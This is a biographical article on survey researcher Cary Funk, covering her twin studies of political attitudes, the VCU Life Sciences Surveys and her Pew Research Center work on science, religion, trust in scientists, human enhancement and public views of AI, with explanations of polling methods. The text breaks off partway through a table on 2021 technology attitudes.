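# Cary Funk: survey researcher and director of science and society research at Pew Research Center

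## Training, university research and the Virginia surveys of science, to 2011

Cary Funk is an American survey researcher who has spent more than two decades studying what the public thinks about science. She directed science and society research at Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, and later became a senior advisor at the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. Her surveys are useful because they put carefully worded questions to random samples of all adults, sometimes repeated those questions over many years, and covered gene editing and artificial intelligence early. She began this work before Pew, at a public university in Virginia, where she ran national surveys on cloning, stem cells and genetic testing.

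### Training and first jobs

Funk earned a master's and a doctorate in social psychology from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to her Pew Research Center staff biography, *Cary Funk*, and the Aspen Institute's *Cary Funk, Ph.D*. She later taught political science.

Her career started in New York at CBS News. There she helped to run polls before elections and also exit polls, in which interviewers question voters as they leave the polling place. According to *Cary Funk*, a ScienceWriters conference biography, she later worked as an election-night analyst for NBC News. She told Zócalo Public Square, a Los Angeles magazine and events series, that in this job a small team reads the exit interviews as they come in and tries to work out that night why people voted as they did.

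She then joined the political science faculty at Rice University in Houston, and later that of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) in Richmond. Her biographies list these posts in order but without years. She was at VCU by August 2001, when fieldwork began for its first national science survey, which she directed. By 2005 she was an associate professor in its school of government. She still held that rank in November 2010, when ScienceWriters' *Carolyn L. Funk* also listed her as director of the Commonwealth Poll, VCU's poll of Virginians.

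That listing uses the name on her academic papers. The main evidence that Carolyn L. Funk and Cary Funk are the same person is that the same VCU e-mail address appears beside "Cary" on the university's survey reports and beside "Carolyn L." on a 2005 journal article. The job titles also match.

The earliest of those papers date from her time with David Sears, a political psychologist at UCLA. His own list of publications (Sears 2015) includes three reviews that he and Funk wrote in 1990 and 1991 on self-interest, the idea that people favour policies that benefit them personally. The title of one, *The Limited Effect of Economic Self-Interest on the Political Attitudes of the Mass Public*, is also its conclusion. The third review is 91 pages long. Sears and Funk also published two papers on how universities teach political psychology.

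Sears thought that leanings people acquire early and keep explain their politics better than their finances do. In *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, Sears and Funk (1999) directly tested whether people keep these leanings. They used the Terman study, which recorded the party and ideology of 1,272 people four times between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. Both proved very stable. The sample was unusual because the psychologist Lewis Terman had picked these people as children for their high intelligence scores, and a less educated group might have drifted more. Still, few studies have followed so many people's politics for so long.

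### Twins and political attitudes

The stability of political leanings doesn't explain where they come from. Most political scientists attributed them to upbringing and debated how far later events could override it. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) tested the possibility of genetic transmission, which their discipline had mostly ignored. The three names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what.

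Identical twins grow from a single fertilised egg and share all their genes. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, as any two siblings do. Both kinds usually grow up in one home with the same parents. Suppose, then, that the likeness between twins on some attitude has only two sources, genes and shared environment:

- identical twins' correlation = genes + shared environment
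- fraternal twins' correlation = half of genes + shared environment

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of the genetic part, so doubling the difference gives heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that researchers attribute statistically to genetic differences. Similar algebra gives the shared environment as twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. The unshared environment is one minus the identical correlation, and it includes everything that keeps identical twins from matching perfectly, as well as measurement error.

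The data came from a large Virginia twin study led by Lindon Eaves, a geneticist at VCU, with extra volunteers from AARP, the association for older Americans. The twins had marked whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about 28 short phrases, such as "school prayer", "property tax" and "the draft". Alford and colleagues compared roughly 2,650 identical pairs with 1,750 fraternal pairs. They left out brother-sister pairs because identical twins are always the same sex, so any difference between males and females would have biased the comparison.

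They also added the 28 answers into an index of conservatism, scoring each conservative answer +1, each liberal one −1 and uncertainty 0. Identical twins' scores correlated at .65 and fraternal twins' at .43. Twice the difference is .44, but the published table lists .43 because it was calculated from unrounded figures.

| Measure | Identical | Fraternal | Heritability | Shared environment | Unshared environment |
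|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 28 items | .47 | .31 | .32 | .16 | .53 |
| Conservatism index | .65 | .43 | .43 | .22 | .35 |
| Feelings toward the two parties | .48 | .32 | .31 | .17 | .52 |
| Party affiliation | .55 | .48 | .14 | .41 | .45 |

In the last row, fraternal twins are nearly as alike in party affiliation as identical twins, so heritability falls to .14 and the shared environment rises to .41. The three researchers had predicted this from studies of religion, where genes seem to matter for how devout people are but hardly at all for which church they belong to. Children of Methodists tend to be Methodists because their parents raised them that way. Liking or disliking the Republicans and Democrats, however, followed the same pattern as other attitudes. The contrast also provides a check on the method, since a quirk of twin research that inflated every heritability estimate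 should have inflated the one for party affiliation too.

A heritability of .43 describes differences across a population, not the share of any one person's conservatism that comes from genes, and the figure can change with the place and the question. On twelve items that were the same or similar in an Australian twin study, average heritability was almost equal (.32 in Virginia, .31 in Australia), but the heritability for "socialism" was .35 in Virginia and .14 in Australia. Alford and colleagues suggested that the word is closer to a party label in Australia. They also said that there are no individual genes for behaviours, and they expected genes to work mostly by changing how people respond to their surroundings.

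Their boldest summary, that genetics accounts for about half of the variation in ideology, deserves more caution than the table. It relies on a correction for the tendency of like-minded people to marry, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and so lowers the heritability estimate. The correction raised heritability from .43 to .53. An upward correction makes sense, but its size is close to a guess because only 304 twin pairs had complete answers from both parents. With so few pairs, the sampling uncertainty around .53 runs from roughly .2 to nearly .9.

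These findings all depend on the assumption that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics. Parents may dress identical twins alike, friends may treat them as a unit, and they may see more of each other as adults. If these similarities shape opinions, their effect is counted as genetic in the formula. Alford and colleagues responded by citing earlier research showing that parents often mistake fraternal twins for identical ones, and that the gap in likeness between the two types persists even among pairs whose parents are mistaken. Twins who see each other more often are not more alike in their attitudes, including conservatism. Studies of twins raised apart find the same gap.

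Critics were not satisfied, and later studies approached the problem in other ways. Funk co-authored a 2009 study, with Peter Hatemi as lead author, that followed twins from age 8 to 18. Through adolescence, identical twins were no more alike politically than fraternal twins. A gap appeared only after they had left home. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents create the gap by treating identical twins the same, unless that treatment takes effect only years later.

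*Not by Twins Alone*, a 2010 paper by Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues but not Funk, added data on the twins' parents and non-twin siblings. Fraternal twins and ordinary siblings are equally close genetically, so if being treated as twins makes people's politics converge, fraternal twins should be more alike than other siblings. Averaging the paper's 28 correlations for pairs of sisters gives about .26 for ordinary sisters, .32 for fraternal twins and .47 for identical twins. The raw figures therefore show a small twin effect, some of which must reflect twins being the same age, and a much larger difference between fraternal and identical twins. Using a fuller statistical model, the team put the genetic share of most attitudes above the earlier estimates. As they acknowledged, the test is indirect. It examines what twins in general have in common, so any effect specific to looking identical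 can only be inferred.

Funk led the next study. In *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Orientations*, Funk, Smith and colleagues (2013) reported the first twin study of American adults that dealt only with political traits. It avoided one weakness of the 2005 paper, which had relied on questions other people wrote for other purposes. They found a core of political predispositions with common genetic and environmental roots, distinct from broader personality traits. The study does not settle the argument about environments, because it rests on the same assumption as the earlier twin research. Together, the later studies make it hard to attribute the whole gap between identical and fraternal twins to upbringing, though the exact percentages remain uncertain.

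### How a survey of a thousand people works

Over the same years, Funk was polling the public about science through the VCU Life Sciences Surveys, national telephone surveys that began in 2001. The third survey was conducted in September 2003, and its report, VCU Life Sciences' *Public Values Science But Concerned About Biotechnology* (2003), describes the procedure in detail.

A sampling firm drew telephone numbers at random so that every residential line, including new and unlisted ones, had a known chance of selection. This made it a probability sample, which is why the 1,003 people interviewed by phone can represent the whole adult population. The researchers then weighted the answers, counting some people more and others less, so that the sample matched the adult population in sex, race, age, education and region.

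The margin of error indicates how far a random sample's result is likely to be from the true figure. For a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, where it simplifies to 0.98/√*n*. For a sample of 1,003 people, that is 0.98/√1,003 ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the result should fall within 3 points of what a survey of every adult with a telephone would find. The margin is larger for small groups, reaching 8 points for the 149 respondents who wanted abortion to be illegal in all circumstances. Comparing two surveys of a thousand people each combines their errors, so a change of less than about 4 points from one year to the next may be only sampling error.

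The margin of error covers only random sampling error. In 2003 interviewers completed interviews in 26% of the sampled households, and no formula can show whether people in the other 74% think differently. VCU Life Sciences warned that the standard calculation is "apt to understate" the real error. Weighting also widens the margin, because it reduces the effective sample size. In *VCU Survey Finds Support for Genetic Research, Testing and Government Spending* (2008), VCU News reported a margin of 3.8 points for 1,005 adults, while the simple formula gives 3.1. The likely reason is an allowance for weighting, and the earlier surveys probably needed a similar one.

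Question wording can matter more than any of this. The 2003 survey asked whether people favoured human cloning technology if doctors used it only to develop new treatments for disease, and 50% were in favour and 48% against. The next question asked the same people whether this use was morally acceptable or wrong. Only 36% called it acceptable, and 53% called it wrong. Neither figure is the true level of support. Because wording affects the answers, pollsters value trend questions, which they repeat in the same words over the years. Any slant in the wording stays the same, so a change in the answers is more likely to be a change in opinion.

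### The VCU Life Sciences Surveys

Funk directed some of the university's surveys, including those of 2001, 2002 and 2003. VCU News, in *Annual nationwide survey on stem cell research, cloning to be released Wednesday* (2004), named David Urban, a marketing professor at the university, as survey director, and VCU News (2006) again quoted Urban as the university's polling expert. By the end of 2007 Funk was survey director again, according to Harris's *Survey finds support for stem cell research* in the Christian magazine *WORLD*, and in 2008 she recorded comments on the results for broadcasters.

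The first survey reached 1,122 adults between 23 August and 2 September 2001, after a summer of news about stem cells. *Americans welcome scientific advancements with caution* (VCU News, 2001) reported that 86% thought developments in science had helped make society better, but 72% agreed that scientific research "doesn't pay enough attention to the moral values of society". The latter figure was 78% among people who said that religion gave their lives a great deal of guidance, and still 55% among those for whom religion was unimportant. Views on genetic testing were also mixed, as 77% wanted it to be easily available but 84% expected health insurers to use the results to deny people coverage.

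Funk's comments on one result went further than the data. Only 21% of respondents had confidence in journalists to protect people from the misuse of genetic information. She told reporters that the public "suspects the media will misuse sensitive information of this nature", but people can doubt that journalists will prevent misuse without suspecting them of it. She also described a major shift from past views of the media, which a first survey could not show by itself.

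Later rounds supplied the earlier readings. The figures below come from the university's reports and releases, with dashes where these give no comparable number.

| Year | Science has made society better | Science pays too little attention to moral values | Favour embryonic stem cell research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 86% | 72% | 48% |
| 2002 | 86% | 69% | 35% |
| 2003 | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| 2007 | – | 63% | 54% |
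| 2008 | 83% | 56% | 57% |
| 2010 | – | – | 62% |

Views of stem cell research probably moved much less than 13 points in 2002, although *Public values science but wary of cloning, stem cell research* (VCU News, 2002) announced a clear drop in support. The stem cell figure later recovered, and answers to other questions followed a similar pattern. The share who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases went from 37% to 29% and back to 37%, and the share with a lot of interest in medical discoveries went from 49% to 40% and back to 47%. People seldom change their minds about abortion and then change back within two years, so the 2002 survey more likely happened to reach a somewhat different set of people. The slow climb in support for stem cell research after 2003 is better evidence of a change in views because it holds over several samples.

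Concern about moral values fell by 16 points between 2001 and 2008, far more than sampling error could explain. The depth of that concern is harder to judge, because respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements. When respondents to the 2007 survey had to choose, 51% said scientific decisions should rest mainly on risks and benefits and 32% said mainly on moral and ethical issues, as VCU News reported in *Widespread Support for Non-Embryonic Stem Cell Research, VCU Life Sciences Survey Shows* (2007). In the same survey, 63% still agreed that science neglects moral values. Many Americans evidently wanted scientists to think harder about ethics but did not want decisions to rest mainly on it.

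The 2003 survey also included two questions about changing a baby's genes, a subject to which Funk returned at Pew. Interviewers asked whether doing so would be an appropriate use of medical advances or would take them too far. When the purpose was cosmetic, such as changing eye or hair colour, 94% said it went too far and 4% said it was appropriate. When the purpose was to reduce the risk of serious diseases, 54% said too far and 41% said appropriate. Purpose clearly mattered a great deal, and because interviewers asked the two questions in random order, a fixed question order does not explain the 40-point gap. The 54% is less secure as a measure of opposition, because no doctor could yet offer the procedure and because the introduction referred to couples who could "pick and choose" a baby's characteristics and put hair colour and disease risk in the same sentence. That wording may well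 have made the medical use sound frivolous.

In the 2008 survey, 57% of respondents said the environment has more influence on behaviour than genes, a subject related to Funk's twin research. The ninth survey, in 2010, added mobile phones to the sample and asked the public, but not scientists, what scientists think about evolution and global warming. VCU News, in *VCU Survey Finds Public Divided over Increasing Offshore Oil Drilling* (2010), reported that 53% believed scientists widely accept the evidence for evolution, while 37% believed the same of global warming and 49% thought many scientists had serious doubts about it.

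## Pew Research Center: religion, scientists and the public, and trust, 2012 to 2023

By early 2012 Funk had moved from the university to Pew Research Center, which studies politics, religion, the media, technology and science through polls and other social research. The center is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder.

### From religion to science

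Funk's first subject at Pew was religion. Pew's *Asian Americans*, published in July 2012, lists her as a senior researcher. Interviewers for the survey behind it, working in English and seven Asian languages, had to speak to more than 65,000 people to find 3,511 Asian American adults. In the foreword, Pew credited Funk as a lead researcher on the survey and coordinator of the two reports based on it. She later told Zócalo Public Square that she liked puzzles such as how to draw a representative sample of a small population.

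Funk and Gregory Smith were the primary researchers for Pew Research Center's *"Nones" on the Rise* (2012), a report on Americans with no religious affiliation. Pew added more than 500 interviews to its regular summer survey, for a total of 958 unaffiliated respondents, enough to describe the group in some detail. The unaffiliated had grown from just over 15% of adults to just under 20% in five years, according to the report's opening, which the blog Rogue Religion (2013) reprinted. Most still said they believed in God.

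Funk was associate director of science research by January 2015 and, according to ScienceWriters, still held that rank in October. By February 2019 she was director of science and society research. She was still director on 16 May 2023, when she, Tyson and colleagues published *Americans' Largely Positive Views of Childhood Vaccines Hold Steady*.

### Scientists and the public in 2015

Pew had polled on science for decades before it announced a more formal programme in January 2015. Funk wrote the programme's first report, *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015), with Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's research on the internet, science and technology. They compared two surveys from the second half of 2014, one of 2,002 adults by telephone and one of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general scientific society,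 online.

The margin of error, after allowing for weighting, was 3.1 points for the public and 1.7 for the AAAS scientists.

Thirteen questions allowed a direct comparison.

| View | Public | AAAS scientists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 37% | 88% | 51 |
| Favour using animals in research | 47% | 89% | 42 |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 28% | 68% | 40 |
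| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 50% | 87% | 37 |
| Humans have evolved over time | 65% | 98% | 33 |
| Population growth will be a major problem | 59% | 82% | 23 |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 52% | 32% | 20 |
| Favour more nuclear power plants | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Childhood vaccines should be required | 68% | 86% | 18 |
| Astronauts are essential to the space programme | 59% | 47% | 12 |
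| Favour more fuel from engineered plants | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Favour more fracking for oil and gas | 39% | 31% | 8 |
| The space station was a good investment | 64% | 68% | 4 |

Eight gaps between the views of scientists and the public were 20 points or more. In the 2015 Pew Research Center press release *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues*, Funk said she and her colleagues were "surprised by the size of those differences and how often they occur". The size of the gaps is informative, but their frequency depends on which issues a pollster picks. Pew chose topics that already had wide public attention, which favours disputed ones.

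Anyone can join AAAS, and Funk and Rainie did not present its members as representative of all American scientists. Among respondents, 72% had a doctorate and 71% were men. Their median age was 59, and about half worked mainly in biomedical fields. Only 18.8% of the 19,984 members AAAS invited completed the survey. Pew weighted the answers by type of membership and a few similar traits, but weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between members who replied and members with the same traits who did not.

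The gap over genetically modified food is too large for these problems to explain. For the share of all invited members calling such food safe to be as low as half, only about 41% of those who did not reply could have held that view, close to the figure for the general public. The surplus of men also explains little of the gap. In the public, 47% of men and 28% of women called the food safe, so a public that was 71% male would have reached about 41%. Education explains more of it, but even among college graduates only 49% thought the food safe.

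AAAS scientists overall were less favourable to fracking than the public, but 53% of the engineers among them and 42% of the earth scientists were in favour, compared with 25% of those in biology and medicine. The scientists with the most relevant training were therefore more favourable than the public, and the overall figure for scientists reflects how many biologists belong to AAAS. The climate change figure does not have this problem, because earth scientists (89%) answered much like the rest (87%).

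The list also mixes questions of fact with questions of policy. Evidence can largely settle whether a food is safe, and the answer of a scientist who knows that evidence deserves extra weight. Whether to allow animal experiments or make vaccines compulsory also depends on values, on which scientists have no special authority, so a gap on these questions need not mean that the public has misunderstood anything. Even on food safety, ignorance may not fully explain the gap, because 67% of the public thought scientists themselves lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of genetically modified crops.

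Funk and Rainie also repeated questions from a pair of 2009 Pew surveys. The share of the public who rated American scientific achievements as above average or the best in the world fell from 65% to 54%, while the share who said science had made life easier fell only from 83% to 79%. Among AAAS scientists, the share who called it a good time for science fell from 76% to 52%, and 83% said federal funding was harder to get than five years earlier.

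In 2014, Funk also returned to a question from her work in Virginia, and 46% of respondents said it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease. The figure was 41% in 2003, and the difference might be due to chance.

A follow-up report in October 2015 covered both of Funk's subjects, religion and science. *Do science and religion conflict?* (Grossman, 2015) reported that 59% of adults saw a conflict between science and religion in general, but only 30% saw one between science and their own beliefs. Highly religious people were the least likely to see conflict. In *Highly religious Americans are less likely to see conflict* (2015), a Pew news release, Funk said that religion was strongly connected to views on only a handful of science topics. Evolution was one of them, and views on it proved unusually hard to measure.

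### The American Trends Panel

Pew tested its evolution question on the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom it surveys repeatedly, mainly online. Pew recruits members by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, so the panel is a probability sample, unlike online polls that anyone can join.

Many people who are randomly invited decline to join, and some members skip surveys, so the respondents may not represent the population. Pew Research Center corrects for this by weighting on sex, race, education, party, past presidential vote and other traits. Suppose Democrats and Republicans were equally numerous in the population but made up 60% and 40% of respondents. If 90% of the Democrats and 65% of the Republicans trusted scientists, the unweighted total would be 80%. Counting each Democrat as 0.83 of a person and each Republican as 1.25 restores the even split and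 lowers the total to 77.5%.

Weighting would not help if Republicans who agree to regular surveys trust scientists more than Republicans who refuse. That seems quite possible, since joining a research panel takes some trust in researchers. Such a bias would inflate measured trust in every survey, but it would distort comparisons over time less if it stayed about the same size.

### How many creationists?

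From 2005, Pew usually asked about evolution in two steps. Interviewers first asked whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, then asked those who chose evolution whether God had guided it. Researchers worried that some religious people who accept evolution might pick the creationist answer simply to affirm their belief in God. They had tried asking about God beforehand in a 2006 experiment, but it made no difference.

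In the spring of 2018 Pew tried something else on the panel. It split the respondents, 2,537 in all according to The Christian Post, at random into two halves. Funk, Smith and David Masci, a Pew writer, described both versions in Scientific American's *How Many Creationists Are There in America?* (2019):

- **Two questions:** Pew asked whether humans had evolved over time or always existed in their present form. It then asked only those who chose evolution whether God had guided or allowed it, or whether it had happened through processes like natural selection without God.
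- **One question:** Pew offered three answers at once. Humans evolved through processes such as natural selection, with no role for God; humans evolved through processes that God or a higher power guided or allowed; or humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time.

Among adults asked two questions, 31% took the creationist position, compared with 18% of those asked one. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a version, the 13-point difference must come from the format or from sampling error, which would rarely exceed 4 or 5 points in half-samples of this size.

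The effect was concentrated among highly religious groups. Among black Protestants, 59% were creationists in the two-question version and 27% in the other. Among white evangelical Protestants, 66% were creationists in the two-question version, but 62% accepted evolution in the other. The results were nearly the same for people with no religious affiliation, with 87% and 88% accepting evolution.

Funk and her coauthors suggested that some believers are reluctant to choose evolution unless they can say that God played a role in it. Consistent with this explanation, Funk reported in Trust Magazine's *How Highly Religious Americans View Evolution Depends on How They're Asked* (2019) that 68% of white evangelicals thought most biologists accept human evolution through processes such as natural selection. Many who chose the creationist answer probably knew what scientists think.

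The blog Why Evolution Is True (2019) objected that the single question also reduced the share who chose evolution without God. A middle option can attract people from both sides, including some who would not have mentioned God unprompted, so the results don't establish that 18% is correct and 31% is wrong.

Gallup's question also offers three answers at once, including evolution guided by God, yet Foust reports that 37% chose the creationist answer in 2024. One likely reason is that Gallup's creationist answer says that "God created human beings", while Pew's does not mention God. A believer who wants to affirm God's role can choose the creationist answer in Gallup's question, but has to choose guided evolution in Pew's single question. If that is right, which answers mention God matters as much as the number of questions.

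Pew Research Center (2019) decided to use the single question in much of its American work and explained the change in an essay on the history of its wording. Funk was on the research team. The essay also explained why Pew had earlier refused to claim a trend from an apparent rise in belief in evolution, from 51% in 2006 to 61% in 2009. Pew had shortened the question, and the whole 2009 survey was about science, which may have put off people with little interest in the subject.

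Pew's large telephone survey of religion in 2014 put the creationist share at 34%. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* reported 17% from the survey's 2023-24 successor, but the later survey used the single question, and Pew warned against comparing the two. Comparing the 17% with the 18% reported for 2018 is more useful, and suggests hardly any change.

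### Confidence in scientists

Since 2016, Pew has tracked how much confidence Americans have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The question is about motives more than competence, so a person could doubt that scientists serve the public and still believe their results.

In a footnote to *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, Funk and Rainie noted that the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, had found fairly stable confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s. In 2012, 40% of adults had a great deal of confidence. However, the sociologist Gordon Gauchat had found in the same data a long decline among conservatives, particularly the more educated ones.

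Funk's work on the subject at Pew includes *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts*, which her Pew staff biography dates to August 2019. Confidence was rising before the pandemic, but the parties disagreed about the role of scientific experts in policy, according to the summary by APO, an Australian research library. The table shows Pew's confidence measure beside a separate question on whether science has had a mostly positive effect on society, with dashes where no figure is given.

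| Survey | At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | Effect of science mostly positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 73% |
| April 2020 | 87% | – |
| November 2021 | – | 65% |
| 2023 | 73% | 57% |
| October 2024 | 76% | – |
| October 2025 | 77% | 61% |

April 2020 is a high baseline, because confidence in scientists had already been rising and the country was looking to them for help with a new disease. Some of the later fall may be a return from that peak. But positive views of science's effect on society also dropped 16 points from their level in 2019, before the pandemic, so a brief surge of goodwill cannot explain the whole decline. The share of adults with a great deal of confidence in scientists also fell, from about four in ten in early 2020 to 28% in October 2025, as Pew reported in *Americans' confidence in scientists* (2026).

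Confidence fell mostly among Republicans. By October 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence, counting independents who lean towards each party. The Spokesman-Review quoted Pew's finding that Democratic views were largely unchanged since before the pandemic. If the two groups are about equal in size and Democrats' confidence held steady, a 10-point fall overall implies that confidence fell roughly 20 points among Republicans.

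Social Science Space (2022) reported a partisan gap even among college graduates: 54% of Democrats had high confidence in medical scientists, compared with 15% of Republicans. This is evidence against the idea that distrust comes mainly from a lack of schooling, and it resembles the pattern Gauchat found before the pandemic.

Americans' confidence in scientists has stopped declining but has recovered only slightly. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) described the rise from 73% to 76%, in a survey of nearly 10,000 adults, as a halt to the pandemic decline. A further one-point rise by October 2025 was within sampling error. Americans still had more confidence in scientists than in business leaders or elected officials.

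### The science team

Funk led the Pew team that did this research. The acknowledgements in Pew Research Center (2020) and Pew Research Center (2022) list Alec Tyson as associate director of the science team and Brian Kennedy as its senior researcher. Tyson, Kennedy and Giancarlo Pasquini were coauthors of the May 2023 vaccine report. Alison Spencer, a junior member of the team, wrote with Funk about the 2021 survey on the effect of science on society. The acknowledgements list people's jobs but not who wrote which question or ran which analysis. Outside firms often did the interviewing, and Pew's methodologists advised on the panel surveys.

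The team also compared how women and men in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs saw fairness at work in its 2018 report, *Women and Men in STEM Often at Odds Over Workplace Equity*.

Kennedy and Tyson (2023) wrote the next major report on trust, *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline*, without Funk. It presented the low figures of November 2023. By November 2025 Eileen Yam was director, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* Kennedy was still senior researcher, and Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) added the latest reading to the confidence series in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*

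## Surveys on human enhancement and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Funk had earlier asked brief telephone survey questions about changing babies' genes, and at Pew she returned to the subject at much greater length. In *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016) surveyed 4,726 members of the American Trends Panel about human enhancement, which means using technology to raise human abilities or lower health risks beyond what treating an illness requires. They chose three examples, none of which was yet being used on healthy people: editing a healthy baby's genes to reduce its lifetime risk of serious disease, implanting a computer chip in the brain to improve concentration, and transfusing synthetic blood to increase speed, strength and stamina.

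### Asking about technologies that hardly anyone knows

Before the survey, 77% of respondents had heard nothing about synthetic blood for this purpose, 61% nothing about brain chips and 42% nothing about gene editing for babies. Funk and her coauthors therefore began each set of questions with a vignette, a short description of one use of a technology. The brain chip vignette explained that researchers were developing implants for people with an illness or disability, and that healthy people might one day use them to concentrate better. Respondents saw the three vignettes in random order.

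To prepare the wording, Pew held six focus groups around the country in January and February 2016, ran 17 online trials with about 100 people each, and consulted six outside advisers. A vignette gives everyone the same information, but that information can push the answers in one direction. The gene-editing vignette ended by telling people that the changes could pass to later generations and alter the genetic characteristics of the population. When a later question raised that prospect separately, 49% said it would make gene editing less acceptable to them. The description probably lowered support somewhat, and the other two vignettes contained no comparable warning.

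After weighting, the margin of error was 2.2 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 2,000 people. Non-response is a bigger worry. Pew then recruited its panel at the end of telephone surveys, in which about 10% of the people sampled took part. Roughly half of those invited joined the panel, some later dropped out, and 68% of the remaining members answered in March 2016, for an overall response rate of 3%. Pew weighted the sample by how many people do volunteer work, presumably because volunteers are more willing to join a panel.

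### Worry, desire and moral doubt

| Share of US adults, March 2016 | Gene editing for babies | Brain chip | Synthetic blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Would want it (for their baby or themselves) | 48% | 32% | 35% |
| Would not want it | 50% | 66% | 63% |
| It meddles with nature and crosses a line | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Morally acceptable | 28% | 23% | 22% |
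| Morally unacceptable | 30% | 37% | 35% |
| Not sure whether it is morally acceptable | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| More benefits than downsides for society | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| More downsides than benefits for society | 28% | 41% | 41% |

Worry and enthusiasm were not opposites. Respondents rated each separately, and 30% were both worried and enthusiastic about gene editing.

Answers to the moral questions depended heavily on the options offered. Given a choice between calling gene editing a line that people should not cross and calling it no different from other ways of bettering ourselves, nearly everyone picked one. A little later, when the same people were asked whether it was morally acceptable and could answer "not sure", 40% did. Many of the opinions given on the first question must therefore have been fairly weakly held.

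Gene editing was the most popular of the three. Funk told Digital Trends, a technology news site, that this may be because people see preventing disease as medicine more than enhancement, or because they weigh changes to their children differently from changes to themselves. Other Pew surveys support the first explanation. In Pew's 2014 survey, 83% said that changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent would take medical advances too far, while 50% said the same about reducing its risk of serious disease. Both questions were about babies, so the purpose must account for most of the difference. In 2018, 72% approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious condition it would have at birth. Somewhat fewer approved of doing so to lower later risks, and a majority opposed doing so to raise intelligence.

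Funk's second explanation may still be partly right. Parents of children under 18 were more cautious about gene editing, whatever the medical benefit. Among them, 59% would not want it for a baby of their own, compared with 50% of all adults.

The 2016 figures can't extend the series that VCU Life Sciences began in 2003, when 41% accepted genetic changes to reduce a baby's disease risk. The most similar questions in 2016 also offered the answers "appropriate" and "too far", but they followed a long vignette and specified how healthy the baby would become. The technology was appropriate to 54% if the baby would always be as healthy as the average person today, and to 42% if it would be far healthier than any human known so far. Acceptance since 2003 would have risen by 13 points using the first figure, but by only 1 point using the second.

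Respondents made a similar distinction for the other two technologies. For synthetic blood, 47% accepted a transfusion that kept people at their own peak, but only 28% accepted one that took them far beyond any known human. For brain chips, the figures were 47% and 30%.

### The reasons people gave

Pew asked people to explain, in their own words, their moral judgement of the first technology they had read about. Of those who called gene editing unacceptable, 34% mentioned changing God's plan, 26% disrupting nature or crossing a line, 9% misuse and 8% unintended consequences. Yet 73% of all respondents thought gene editing would be used before anyone fully understood its health effects. Doubts about safety were common, but they were seldom why people called gene editing wrong, so better safety data might reassure many people who worry about it without changing the minds of most moral objectors.

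Objections to brain chips were more mixed. Of those who found them unacceptable, 21% cited the Bible or God's plan, 19% cited nature, and 17% cited the danger that someone could control or misuse the chip. Some compared the implant to the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. Among people who accepted gene editing, the most common argument, given by 32%, was that humans are always improving themselves and should do so.

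Views on enhancement differed more by religion than by education or income. Among the most religiously committed, measured by prayer, attendance at services and the importance of religion in their lives, 64% said gene editing meddled with nature, compared with 28% of the least committed. The gap remained after Funk and colleagues accounted for sex, race, age and education. Enhancement is therefore, like evolution, one of the few scientific subjects on which Funk found a strong connection with religion. Pew Research Center revised the figures for white Protestants in November 2016 because it had originally sorted them into evangelical and mainline groups based partly on older answers.

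Women were more wary than men of all three technologies. Among people who had heard of gene editing, 57% would want it for their baby, compared with 37% of those who had heard nothing about it. Funk and her coauthors pointed out that people who like new technology may read more about it, so the difference does not necessarily show that information made people more favorable.

### Six technologies in 2021

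Pew surveyed 10,260 adults about both artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement from 1 to 7 November 2021. Funk reported the results with Lee Rainie, Monica Anderson and Alec Tyson in *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). Two Pew teams worked on the report, Funk and Tyson's on science and Rainie's on the internet and technology, which was also Anderson's field. Anderson had helped with the 2016 enhancement report as a research associate and later co-wrote other Pew reports on AI. Rainie moved in 2023 to Elon University in North Carolina to direct its Imagining the Digital Future Center, where he continued to poll on AI. A survey he led there in January 2025 found that 52% of American adults used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

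The 2021 survey again used vignettes, six of them. Rainie and colleagues wanted to "root opinion in a specific context", and picked uses already under debate. They chose facial recognition by police because of arguments about police reform after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, and driverless cars because companies were testing them on public roads.

| Widespread use of | Good idea for society | Bad idea | Unsure or no answer |
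|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Algorithms that find false information on social media | 38% | 31% | 31% |
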